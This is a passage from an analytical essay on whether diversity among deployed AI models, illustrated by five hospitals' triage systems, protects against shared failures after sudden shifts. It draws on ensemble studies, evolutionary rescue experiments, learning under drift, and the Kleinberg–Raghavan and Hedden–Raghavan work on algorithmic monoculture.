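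*From Small to Large* (2026), a medical comparison of language models, found a similar result on ordinary questions. A majority vote of 12 models was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. Even the best possible committee, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the results, reached just 89.4%.

However, the ensembles that Abe and colleagues tested consisted mostly of similar networks, and combining models with different training may help more. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared networks that differed in their settings, architecture, training method or data. The more their training differed, the less their errors overlapped. Two networks that were each about 76.5% accurate on ordinary photographs reached 83.4% when combined, and adding even a much weaker network could improve on a strong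 one. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* illustrates this for language models with a single hand-picked question, which a mixed group answered correctly and a stronger group got wrong because nearly all the GPT models in it made the same mistake.

Minor differences in training add little diversity. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of one language model to judge responses, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second version to the group raised the group's effective number of models by only 0.11.

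Developers can also train models to disagree, but the results conflict. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) reports that rewarding disagreement during training raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 2.3% to 3.6%, depending on the type of ensemble. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) found no improvement from enforcing different predictions. It also compared 165 groups drawn from 11 architectures, and the more diverse groups did very slightly better.

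*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) cautions that training large networks to disagree makes some of their correct answers wrong. These networks are right about most familiar inputs, and no training method can single out in advance the answers that will be wrong. The harm should be smaller after a severe shift, when fewer answers are correct, which might explain part of the conflict. But a hospital using this method to protect against a shift would have to accept more mistakes under ordinary conditions.

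### Hospitals, hedge funds and weather records

Real shifts are messier than corrupted photographs. The first months of COVID-19 should have been an ideal test, since thousands of hospitals were already using prediction models, but none of the available studies compares several models' errors before and after the shift. The study of sepsis alerts in 24 American hospitals covered only one model and counted alerts, not mistakes. The Toronto study measured accuracy, but also for only one model. The five Brazilian models were tested on the same patients, but they had been trained on COVID-19 patients, so their errors can't be compared with errors from before the shift.

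These cases show that a sudden change can disturb one model in many places within weeks, but not whether a different model would have coped. Even comparing two hospitals with different models would not have isolated the models' effect, because so much else was changing in hospitals at the same time.

In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of separate hedge funds that used computers to choose shares lost heavily at the same time. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, could not see the funds' programs, so they simulated a simple strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners. The strategy lost 6.85% over three days, then gained 5.92% on the fourth.

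Their explanation is that one or more large funds had to sell their holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, and some of those funds then sold too. If this is right, the funds' similarity both made them vulnerable to the same shock and helped to create it, because each fund's sales made conditions worse for the others. Triage models don't normally affect one another in this way, though they might if five hospitals all sent their patients to the same specialist centre.

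Switching strategies was also risky, because a fund that gave up its strategy on the third day took the losses and missed most of the rebound. But Khandani and Lo inferred all this from a simulated strategy and monthly reported fund returns. Their evidence fits the explanation well, but it doesn't prove that more varied strategies would have prevented the losses.

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner comparison, because forecasters run several very different models at once and can later check them against the actual weather. Traditional models solve equations of physics. AI models learn from a few decades of past weather, so a record-breaking heatwave is hotter than anything in their training data for that place. *Beyond the record* (2026) points out that the physical equations don't change when a record is broken. This suggests that the AI models would fail together on such events while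 the physical model kept working.

Some evidence fits this. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that a leading physical model forecast record-breaking extremes much more often than AI models did. The physical model tended to score better when researchers looked only at extremes that had occurred, but the AI models tended to score better when false alarms counted more heavily than misses. Those AI models in effect targeted the average or middle outcome, which made them less likely to forecast extremes.

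Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested AI models that forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single one. These models beat the leading physical system on record-breaking heat in every region studied. *Beyond the record* reaches a similar conclusion for most of the variables it covers. So the earlier models' apparent weakness came at least partly from what they were trained to predict. None of these studies reports how often the AI and physical models missed the same event, which a forecaster would need to know before deciding whether to keep the physical model as a backup.

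### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether deployed models' failures become more alike when conditions change suddenly. Such a test would take one population of models, matched for accuracy on familiar cases, and measure how often they fail together before and after the same shift, with no repairs in between.

For the five hospitals, a good test would compare three kinds of group: copies of one model with different instructions, products built on one foundation model, and products built on different foundation models. The researchers should match the groups' accuracy before the shift, because a more accurate group would have fewer joint failures regardless of its diversity. They should not match accuracy after the shift, because a smaller loss of accuracy is one of the benefits diversity might bring.

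Suppose a main model and its spare each fail on 10% of patients before the shift and 30% after it, and the spare is initially right in half of the main model's failures. If that share stays at half after the shift, both models fail on 15% of patients. If it drops to a tenth, both fail on 27%. Each model's accuracy is the same in the two cases, so a study that reported only accuracy would not show the difference.

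Such a study would have to be large, mainly because failures are rare before the shift. Estimating the spare's success rate to within 3 percentage points would take about 1,000 failures, and so more than 10,000 patients. The study would also need several different shifts, since some epidemics might expose a weakness that the models share and others might not.

The researchers would also have to decide how to treat difficult cases. Jo and colleagues found it hard to tell shared weaknesses from hard questions, and this would be harder still after a shift, because a new disease that every model gets wrong will seem difficult by definition. Judgements from doctors who saw the same information would give an independent standard of difficulty, as they did in the comparison of dermatology models.

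Researchers could test this with hospital records from 2019 and 2020. They could train a varied set of models on patients from before the COVID-19 pandemic, freeze the models, and run them on patients who arrived in the following months. Today's language models would be harder to test this way because their training data includes a great deal about COVID-19. To test them, hospitals would need to start recording the outputs of several models now, including spare models whose outputs they don't act on, and wait for conditions to change in a new way.

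## Rate of change: when a shift outruns switching and repair

A test of frozen models would show how much protection diversity gives on the first day of a shift. In practice, suppliers keep retraining their models and hospitals sometimes replace them, so how long that protection has to last depends on how fast conditions change compared with how fast people respond. Biologists make the same comparison when they study populations that evolve while their environment keeps changing.

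### A population that trails its environment

The rescue formula assumes one abrupt change followed by stability. In the moving-optimum model, the ideal value of a trait instead keeps rising by k units per generation. A well-adapted population hardly evolves at first, because selection is weak near the ideal. As the population falls behind, selection gets stronger until the population evolves as fast as the ideal moves. It then trails by a constant distance, k/φ, where φ is again the share of the gap that selection closes each generation.

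The population survives in the long run only if its average member can still replace itself at that distance. Average fitness there is

W = W_max · √(ω²/V) · exp(−(k/φ)² / 2V)

Setting W to 1 and solving for k gives the critical rate of change:

k_c = φ√(2V ln(W_max√(ω²/V))), with φ = σ_g²/V and V = σ_g² + σ_e² + ω²

W_max is the fitness of a perfectly adapted individual, σ_g² is the heritable variance in the trait, and σ_e² is the non-heritable variance. ω² is larger when deviating from the ideal trait value reduces fitness less.

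Suppose ω² is 20, σ_e² is 0.5, W_max is 1.5 and the heritable variance, σ_g², is 0.5. Then k_c is about 0.095 trait units per generation. Doubling the heritable variance to 1 raises k_c to about 0.185. In both cases the population can trail by about 4 units before it starts to shrink, but at that distance the population with more heritable variance evolves almost twice as fast.

In the first example, one trait unit equals one standard deviation of the trait, so the critical rate is about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, conclude that real populations usually can't sustain genetic change faster than that. The critical rate in the second example is about 0.15 standard deviations per generation, so a tenth is only a rule of thumb. Uecker and colleagues warn that estimates for particular species are very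 uncertain, because biologists seldom know precisely the heritable variance or how much fitness falls when a trait misses the ideal.

The next table applies the first example to a total change of 10 units that arrives at different speeds and then stops, assuming the population starts at its maximum size.

| Time over which the ideal moves 10 units | Units per generation | Lowest population size |
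|---|---|---|
| All at once | – | Less than a trillionth of the original |
| 25 generations | 0.4 | About 1 in 24 million |
| 50 generations | 0.2 | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 100 generations | 0.1 | No decline |
| 200 generations | 0.05 | No decline |

A population of 10,000 would almost certainly die out in the first two cases and would shrink to two or three individuals in the third. In the fourth, the change is slightly faster than the critical rate, but it ends before the population has fallen far enough behind to shrink.

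Variation helps here in a different way than in the five-hospital example. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that when the ideal moves too fast, the population dies out because all its members have low fitness, not just the worst-adapted ones. Variation doesn't buffer any of them, but it gives selection differences to act on in every generation, so the whole population can follow a faster-moving ideal.

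They also find that the critical rate is highest when selection is fairly strong. If selection is too strong, ordinary variation around the average already kills many individuals. If it is weak, the population falls far from the ideal before selection moves it at the required speed. A hospital that tolerates small errors could have a similar problem, since its model may be badly out of date before anyone sees a need to retrain it.

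### Bacteria that need a stepping stone

Experiments mostly support the prediction that slower change makes survival more likely. Uecker and colleagues trace the evidence back to 1887, when Dallinger found that a culture of protists died out unless the temperature rose slowly. They also list similar later results in viruses, bacteria, yeast and algae.

Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013) tested 1,255 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* against the antibiotic rifampicin. Macmillan's *Apply What You've Learned*, a textbook exercise based on the experiment, describes three treatments. The dose reached its maximum right after the first transfer to fresh medium in the "sudden" treatment, halfway through the experiment in the "moderate" treatment, and only at the end in the "gradual" treatment. Populations were more likely to die out when the change was sudden.

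That comparison has a weakness, because the gradual populations also spent less time at the maximum dose. The genetic results are more informative. According to the University of Washington's *mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013), survivors of the slower treatments often carried several mutations. The researchers engineered bacteria with one mutation at a time and found that some mutations helped only at low doses. But bacteria with such a mutation were more likely to gain a second one, and the two together gave protection at the full dose. Populations exposed to the full dose at once got no benefit from the first mutation, so only a single mutation that was strong enough on its own could save them.

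A faster shift therefore shortens the time available and also removes some of the solutions. The basic rescue formula omits the second effect because it assumes that one mutation is enough.

Large steps can be nearly as bad as a single jump. In *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, bacterial lineages died out when researchers kept raising the dose by 50% or 100% at a time. Cell density often dropped beforehand, leaving fewer cells to carry over to the next dose, and so less variation when the lineage needed more.

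Marrec and Bitbol calculate that when conditions worsen gradually, a mutant that appears late is more likely to take over than one that appears early, because its advantage has grown and fewer ordinary individuals remain to compete with it. They also find that slower deterioration makes rescue more likely for small populations and for those with low mutation rates. Something similar may happen in a software market. A supplier with an unusual triage model will probably find more buyers once the leading product has visibly begun to fail, provided the decline is slow enough for the supplier to stay in business until then.

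Mixed populations don't always cope better with sudden change. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* models a population of microbes containing cooperators, whose activity benefits their neighbours, and cheaters, which take the benefit without contributing. It predicts that the mixed population will survive if conditions deteriorate slowly but not if they deteriorate suddenly, whereas the speed makes no difference to a population of cooperators alone. The cheaters are therefore a burden when change is sudden. Hospitals that leave the checking of AI models to other hospitals might be a similar burden, whichever models they use.

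### When slow change loses the best variant

Slow change also has a disadvantage if the population depends on variants it already has. Guzella, Dey and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Slower environmental change hinders adaptation from standing genetic variation*, using nematodes, tiny worms that reproduced only by fertilising themselves in this experiment. All the populations came from one genetically varied ancestral population that had adapted to a salt concentration of 25 millimoles per litre. Four populations moved straight to 305 millimoles per litre. For seven others, the concentration rose by 8 millimoles per litre each generation and reached 305 after 35 generations.

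In the sudden treatment, one lineage, L28, took over. In the gradual treatment, a different lineage, L11, spread first. When both were revived from frozen stocks and tested, L11 multiplied faster below a salt level of about 225 units, and L28 multiplied faster above it. Selection in the gradual treatment therefore worked against L28, the lineage the worms would eventually need, for roughly the first 25 generations.

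Guzella and colleagues then took frozen worms from generation 35 of all seven gradual populations and kept them at high salt for 30 more generations, in large and small groups.

| Gradual populations | Did L28 spread at high salt? |
|---|---|
| Three | In none of the groups |
| One | Only in the large groups |
| Two | Only in some of the small groups |
| One | In all groups |

The most likely explanation for the first row is that L28 had become so rare that chance eliminated it. The researchers acknowledge that freezing and thawing may have contributed, since a rare lineage can easily be missing from the survivors. Because the experiment kept the number of worms steady, it shows that slow change can hinder adaptation, but not that it makes extinction more likely.

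The result doesn't contradict Lindsey and colleagues' findings. Their bacteria depended largely on new mutations, which had time to build on one another when change was slow. The worms had too few generations for new mutations to matter much, so slow change could only select among the existing lineages, and for most of the time it favoured the wrong one.

AI markets could lose useful models in the same way. If an infection became a little more severe each season, hospitals might drop a cautious triage model in the early seasons, then find that nobody sold it anymore when the infection became dangerous. Keeping a stored copy would guard against this.

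### How well a learning system can follow a moving target

Machine-learning researchers also study versions of the moving optimum. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) consider a learner that receives a stream of correctly labelled examples while the rule that determines the labels changes. They derive bounds on the learner's error at any given time, including when the speed of the drift varies.

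A rough calculation shows why such a learner can't eliminate its errors. If it learns from only the latest m examples, the error from having too little data is proportional to 1/m, and the error from out-of-date examples is proportional to m. The total is roughly d/m + Δm, where d reflects how complicated the rule is and Δ is how much the rule changes per example. This total is smallest when m = √(d/Δ), where it equals 2√(dΔ).

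With d at 10 and Δ at 0.00001, the learner should use the last 1,000 examples and will be wrong about 2% of the time. If the rule changes 100 times as fast, it should use only the last 100, and its error rises to about 20%. Faster drift causes more errors however well the learner is designed. *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning of Drifting Concepts* describes the same pattern in simulations where the target moves at every step in the worst direction for the learner. The error settles at a steady level that depends on the learning method and how fast the target drifts, much as the evolving population settles at a steady distance from its ideal.

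Hospitals that retrain their models at intervals rather than continuously also face a critical rate of change. Suppose a vaccination campaign raises the vaccinated share of patients by one percentage point a week, and a model that predicts deaths remains acceptable until that share has moved 20 points from its level in the training data. If the hospital retrains every 12 weeks on records that are on average four weeks old, the gap never exceeds 16 points. If it retrains once a year on similar records, the gap reaches 56 points. The hospital can therefore handle a change of up to 1.25 points a week (20/16) if it retrains every 12 weeks, but only 0.36 (20/56) if it retrains yearly.

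This calculation does not depend on the number of different models in use. An evolving population needs variation to keep up with its environment, but a hospital needs only recent data and someone to retrain the model. The evolving population in the first example closes only 2.4% of the gap per generation, whereas a developer with good new data can close most of it in a single retraining.

### Adapting without the right answers

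"Good new data" includes correct labels, which for triage means knowing what was wrong with each patient. In the first weeks of an epidemic, hospitals have new patients but few such labels. Self-training is a way to update a model without them. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes the gradual version. Developers start with a model trained on labelled examples, use it to label a batch of newer examples, train a second model on those labels, and repeat the process with each later batch.

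In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) tried this with models that classify photographs of high-school seniors by gender. They trained the first model on labelled pictures from 1905 to 1935 and wanted it to work on pictures from 1969 to 1973.

| Method | Accuracy on the later pictures |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75% |
| Self-training directly on the later pictures | 77% |
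| Self-training on successive batches of the 14,000 unlabelled pictures from the years between | 84% |

The original model was 98% accurate on other pictures from its own period, so moving through the intervening years recovered about 9 of the 23 points it had lost. Jumping straight to the end recovered only 2.

Kumar and colleagues explain the difference using the margin, the distance between a model's dividing line and the examples on either side of it. If each step moves the examples by less than the margin, the old model still labels nearly all of them correctly, and the next model learns from mostly correct labels. A larger jump can carry examples over the line, so that the old model mislabels them and the new one learns its mistakes. In one case they constructed, a model that is perfect at the start gets every example wrong two steps later, and self-training on the final data doesn't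 help.

Small steps can also be unsafe, because errors build up. Kumar and colleagues prove a guarantee in which each step can multiply the model's loss (which is never less than its error rate) by 2/(1 − ρR), where ρ is the size of the step and 1/R is the margin. If each step is half the margin, the factor is 4. Ignoring the other terms in the guarantee, a loss of 1% could grow to 4%, 16% and then 64% in three steps. This is a worst case, but they also constructed examples in which the loss grows exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

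Their work also shows that gradual self-training did not help when a few more of the old pictures were replaced with new ones at each step. The mixture changed slowly, but every new picture was as unlike the old ones as it would have been in a single jump. Epidemics often arrive in this way. Patients with the new disease may be 1% of arrivals one week, 2% the next and 4% the week after, but even the first of them has symptoms that the model misreads. An infection whose symptoms change slightly from one variant to the next would be much easier for the model to adapt to.

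Hospitals can also adapt a language model without training it, by supplying new information with each question. The reference passages in the radiology experiment by Wind and colleagues worked this way, although they did not make joint failures rarer. For a new disease, somebody would first have to learn enough to write the passage, but every hospital could then use it the same day, whichever model it had.

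### Onset, detection, switching and repair

An effect can be more gradual or more abrupt than its cause. Marrec and Bitbol note that bacteria lose fitness gradually even when they receive an antibiotic all at once. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* gives the opposite example of a climate that changes abruptly once it passes a tipping point. For deployed models, the speed that matters is how quickly errors accumulate compared with how long people take to notice them and switch to another model, or patch or retrain the one they have.

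Several cases from earlier sections give a sense of these times.

| Stage | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Google redirects requests to a new Gemini version, May 2025 | One day |
| Onset | Share of patients setting off sepsis alerts more than doubles in 24 hospitals, 2020 | Within three weeks |
| Detection and first response | University of Michigan pauses its sepsis alerts, 2020 | Three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission |
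| Detection and repair | Three infrastructure bugs intermittently degrade Claude's output, 2025 | August to early September |
| Retraining | Toronto model that predicts deaths, simulated deployment | Best results with the latest 60 days of records |

In Michigan, excess alerts were easy to notice, but the response still took about as long as the onset and did not supply a better model. The Claude bugs were not caused by a new kind of input, and the company that had to fix them controlled the whole system, yet they still lasted into a second month. The Toronto figure suggests a further delay, because thirty days after an abrupt shift, half of a 60-day window still consists of patients from before it.

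These are single cases, chosen because they were documented, and they measure slightly different things. They suggest that noticing and repairing an unfamiliar failure is more likely to take weeks than days.

Detection is slow partly because it takes many cases to distinguish a real failure from chance. Suppose a triage model normally misjudges 10% of patients but 30% of those with a new disease. If staff follow up 25 of the new patients and treat six or more errors as an alarm, they have an 81% chance of catching the failure and a 3% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that sees five such patients a week needs five weeks to reach 25, plus the time it takes to learn what was wrong with them.

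Sharing a model helps here. If all five hospitals in the region use the same model and pool their records, they reach 25 patients in one week, whereas five different models would each need their own 25 patients. Disagreement among the five models can't give an early warning either, because models at different hospitals never assess the same patient.

The harm from delay depends on how fast the outbreak grows. The next table uses invented times. Each hospital sees five new patients in the first week. Staff learn each patient's outcome at once and notice the problem at the end of the week in which they reach 25 new patients. They then need one week to activate a standby model, three to install a supplier's patch, or five to retrain the model.

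| Protection | Patients assessed before it begins, if the weekly number stays at five | If the weekly number doubles each week |
|---|---|---|
| Working model already in use | 0 | 0 |
| Standby model | 30 | 75 |
| Supplier's patch | 40 | 315 |
| Retrained model | 50 | 1,275 |

A hospital that has to wait for retraining exposes only 20 more patients to the failing model than one with a standby model in the steady outbreak, but 1,200 more in the fast one. Detection takes three weeks in the fast outbreak instead of five, but this prevents far fewer exposures than the later delays add.

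### Which protection arrives in time

If harm builds up faster than anyone can detect it, only existing variation among models can help, along with doctors and nurses who don't rely on the model. That variation protects a hospital in those first weeks only if its own model happens to work, or if the hospital already combines several models or has a doctor review the cases on which the models disagree.

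When a shift is too fast for repair, hospitals can still switch to another model once staff have noticed the failure. This again requires a working alternative to exist already, but now one such model can in principle serve the whole region. The benefit depends on preparation. A standby that the hospital has already connected to its records and tested might take over in a week, whereas buying and installing a new product could easily take longer than waiting for the original supplier's patch.

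When conditions change more slowly than developers can retrain, diversity matters much less. A single supplier with current data, correct labels and a short retraining schedule can keep one model nearly up to date, and five suppliers would each have to do the same work. The benefits of diversity are then mostly indirect. Five suppliers are less likely to all misread the change in the same way, and retired models may be needed again.

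Hospitals have to choose among these protections before they know how fast a shift will be, because only protections already in place can help with the fastest shifts. A hospital that retrains its models every month is well prepared for a vaccination campaign but may have no defence in the first three weeks of a new disease.

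## What diversity costs, and the case for one good model

A hospital that keeps several models ready for an epidemic may make worse decisions in ordinary weeks than it would with one good model. But diversity doesn't always have this drawback. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, in a theoretical model of hiring, two firms that share an accurate algorithm can make worse decisions overall than two firms with less accurate private methods, even if conditions never change.

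### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an outside vendor's algorithm, which gives every firm the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

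One way to represent imperfect rankings is the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order:

Pr(ranking) = φ^(−d) / Z

Here d is the number of wrongly ordered pairs, Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and φ, which is greater than 1, measures accuracy.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. Each firm's own evaluator has a φ of 2 and ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time. The algorithm has a φ of 2.15 and does so 59% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

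| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 61.7, but would have got 62.1 if both had used their own evaluators.

This is because the second firm to hire no longer gets a second opinion. If the shared algorithm ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person. With separate evaluators, the best candidate stays unemployed only if both firms prefer somebody else. The best candidate stays unemployed 11.6% of the time when the firms use separate evaluators, compared with 12.9% when they share the algorithm.

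Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. Their theorem has two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on a list must still be better, on average, than the second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' private evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

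The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but some other models of ranking don't. In the Plackett-Luce model, which fills each place in turn by a weighted lottery among the remaining candidates, sharing a ranking has no effect. In one case with 15 candidates and a different kind of error, a firm did slightly better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate independent one.

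### How much there is to lose

The loss in the example is under 1%, and it disappears if the algorithm's φ is above about 2.22. Most of the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average hire was worth 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, with two firms and three candidates, the loss was about 4%. They could construct much worse cases only by allowing candidates who would leave a firm worse off, so that sharing could turn a total gain into a loss.

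They did not determine how large the loss could be when no candidate has a negative value. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that firms choosing freely among any number of shared and private sources always achieve at least half of the best possible total.

The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. If at least half of the best arrangement's value lies in candidates whom other firms have already hired, the actual total includes that half. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available to firms that switch to the source they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already get at least that much.

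The guarantee requires, roughly, that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources can violate this condition without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. The condition is a serious restriction here because the imagined new disease makes very sick patients look mildly ill. A triage model might then rank them below healthier patients most of the time, and the bound would no longer apply.

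### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan later joined Hedden in defending monoculture against its critics. The two examine the objections mainly as they apply to hiring, and challenge several of the critics' premises.

Even if every firm uses the same hiring algorithm, a person rejected by one firm need not be rejected by all of them. When one firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up moves to the top of the list for the next firm. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up unemployed whether the firms use one algorithm or many. Using many algorithms would employ more people if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but only because that assumption creates more jobs.

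Critics also think a single algorithm is more likely than several to shut out a whole social group. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. A shared algorithm shuts out a group only if it ranks all the members in the bottom ten. Ninety different algorithms seem far less likely to all rank a group that low, but they can shut it out without doing so, because someone who comes second on every list still gets no job if each list has a different person at the top. Which system excludes more groups depends on the assumptions made about the algorithms' biases, and Hedden and Raghavan find no assumption clearly more realistic than the rest.

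Variety also doesn't guarantee that different people miss out each year. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. One firm ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire the same two people and B is unemployed again. If both firms had used the same ranking, reversing it would have changed who missed out.

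Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove under monoculture, because a single ranking determines the outcome. With many algorithms, the outcome also depends on how their rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

They take the argument about accuracy more seriously but question two of its assumptions. Separate algorithms rarely make independent errors, so polyculture offers fewer second opinions than the simple models suggest. Firms can also look for information that their competitors lack, and profit by finding good people whom a shared algorithm keeps overlooking.

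This second reply may be weaker when AI agents make the choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models kept giving similar answers even when the payoffs rewarded them for differing, whereas people learned to differ. The paper's own simulation of a freight market gives more support to Hedden and Raghavan. The agents began in extreme agreement, but how long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models. Prices, capacities and ratings all changed in response to the agents' choices.

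### From job vacancies to patients

The argument about a fixed number of jobs does not apply to most failures after a sudden shift. A triage model that flags every patient above a certain risk score can flag all of the new patients or none. Hedden and Raghavan set aside fixed score cutoffs in hiring because they create extra jobs, but such cutoffs are ordinary in medicine. They recognise that fields without a fixed number of places, such as film awards, may differ, and they leave medicine to future work.

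When beds run out, triage becomes more like hiring. If a region has 100 intensive-care beds and 150 patients who need one, 50 will go without, and the hospitals' choice of models affects only which 50. A shared model that underestimates how serious the new disease is could lead hospitals to give nearly every bed to patients with other illnesses, whereas five different models would probably spread the errors more widely.

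The point about inspection carries over better. Investigators have one model to examine, and all the hospitals' records are evidence about it. But they lose a comparison, because if every hospital sends the same kinds of patients home on the model's advice, none has records of how such patients fare when admitted.

This is close to what Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture, that it explores too little. They model it with two options of unknown quality. Each user picks whichever option has the better record so far, then adds the result to the record. If the better option has an unlucky start, users may abandon it for good. When the users are split into groups with separate records, each group has its own chance of sticking with the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to identify the better option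 if the groups are separate.

They measure success by what an observer with all the groups' records could conclude. Five hospitals would also have to pool their records to benefit, and "long enough" may be too long in an epidemic. A single system can also explore on purpose, for instance by sending a few randomly chosen low-risk patients to a doctor.

### One ensemble instead of several models

Hedden and Raghavan's most important argument is that a monoculture can include all the models in a polyculture, because one operator could run them all and combine their outputs into a single ensemble. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they compared three systems: one noisy estimate of each candidate that all firms shared, a separate estimate for each firm, and a shared average of all the separate estimates. The shared average selected the best people because it used all the information in every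 decision. The separate estimates came a close second, and the single estimate was further behind.

That argument is about averages, and an ensemble affects the chance of total failure differently. Suppose the five hospitals' models fail independently after a shift. Each hospital could use its own model, or one operator could run all five and send every hospital the majority answer.

| Chance that each model fails | Failing hospitals on average, separate models | Failing hospitals on average, shared ensemble | All five fail, separate models | All five fail, shared ensemble |
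|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 60% | 3.0 | 3.4 | 8% | 68% |

After a moderate shift, the ensemble roughly halves the average number of failures but makes it far more likely that every hospital fails at once. After a shift so severe that most models are wrong, it does worse on both measures, because its wrong answers replace the correct ones at hospitals whose own models still work. Shared weaknesses among the models would reduce the ensemble's advantage in the first two rows.

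The rule for combining answers also matters. Averaging works well if errors follow a bell curve. Taking the highest score can also work, but Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that, if models occasionally make enormous errors, the highest score becomes uninformative as the number of models grows. A new disease might cause such errors, and an operator who had chosen the rule using past patients would not know that it had.

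Hedden and Raghavan observe that one system can always match a polyculture by simulating it. The operator could assign a different model to each hospital, which would keep the chance of all five models failing at 0.2%, as in the second row. But the hospitals would still depend on one operator. If there is a 1% chance that a faulty update or an outage disables the whole service, the chance that all five hospitals lose a working model rises to about 1.2%.

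An operator also has a reason to remove models from an ensemble, because running five costs more than running one. In ordinary weeks the fourth and fifth may almost never change the answer, so removing them would seem sensible until conditions changed. Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that ensembling is always feasible, since somebody has to collect all the data and build every model.

### What variety costs in ordinary weeks

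The most obvious drawback of polyculture is that some patients get a weaker model. Suppose the best triage model misjudges 10% of patients and four alternatives each misjudge 12%. If five equally busy hospitals each use a different one of these models, the region's average error rate is 11.6%. If the region sees 1,000 patients a week, that means 16 more errors a week than if every hospital used the best model, or about 8,300 more over ten years.

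If a serious shift comes once in ten years, diversity has to prevent more than 8,300 errors in that one episode to break even. If a new disease brought in 500 patients a week and the best model misjudged all of them for ten weeks, it would make only 5,000 errors. Errors during an epidemic may be deadlier, which would favour diversity. Even so, it's hard to justify giving four hospitals a clearly worse model in case such a shift occurs.

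Keeping an alternative model running in the background causes far fewer errors than using it for live decisions. When the older sepsis model went on calculating scores after its successor had taken over the alerts, it didn't affect any patient's care, but it still required computing and maintenance.

Every extra model also needs testing. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 900 patients whose outcomes it knows. One hospital can test five models on the same 900 patients, but five hospitals that each test a different model on their own patients need about 4,500 in total.

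Diversity also makes security harder. If each system has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, five independent systems have a 23% chance that at least one is breached. That may be acceptable if a breach affects only one hospital, but not if the hospitals share a network through which an intruder can reach everyone's records.

Diversity can slow repair if each hospital has to wait for its own supplier. Suppose a supplier takes anywhere from two to ten weeks to fix its model, with all times equally likely. A single supplier takes six weeks on average. If five suppliers work independently, the first finishes after 3.3 weeks on average and the last after 8.7. Diversity shortens the wait if all the hospitals can adopt the first repaired model. Otherwise, the average hospital still waits six weeks, and hospitals with the slowest supplier wait much longer. Small suppliers with a fifth of the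 market each might also have fewer engineers to spare for repairs.

Variety can also make a system harder to predict. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI in a financial setting. Algorithms that learned by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour like a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and unpredictable. A supervisor might prefer this unpredictability to a run, but would find it harder to plan for.

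### Dividing the training data

If the supply of training data is fixed, more models means less data for each. Hodel and West compared this drawback with the benefits of variety when models learn from one another's output (*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, December 2025). They were concerned with model collapse, in which a model that trains repeatedly on its own output loses rarer information and becomes less accurate.

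The researchers started with identical copies of a small language model and divided a set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. After training, each model wrote continuations of passages from its share of the original text. They then pooled and shuffled all the output, divided it equally again and used it for the next round of training. They did this ten times, with two families of model.

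After each round, they measured the models' perplexity on a fixed set of human-written text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word or part of a word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options.

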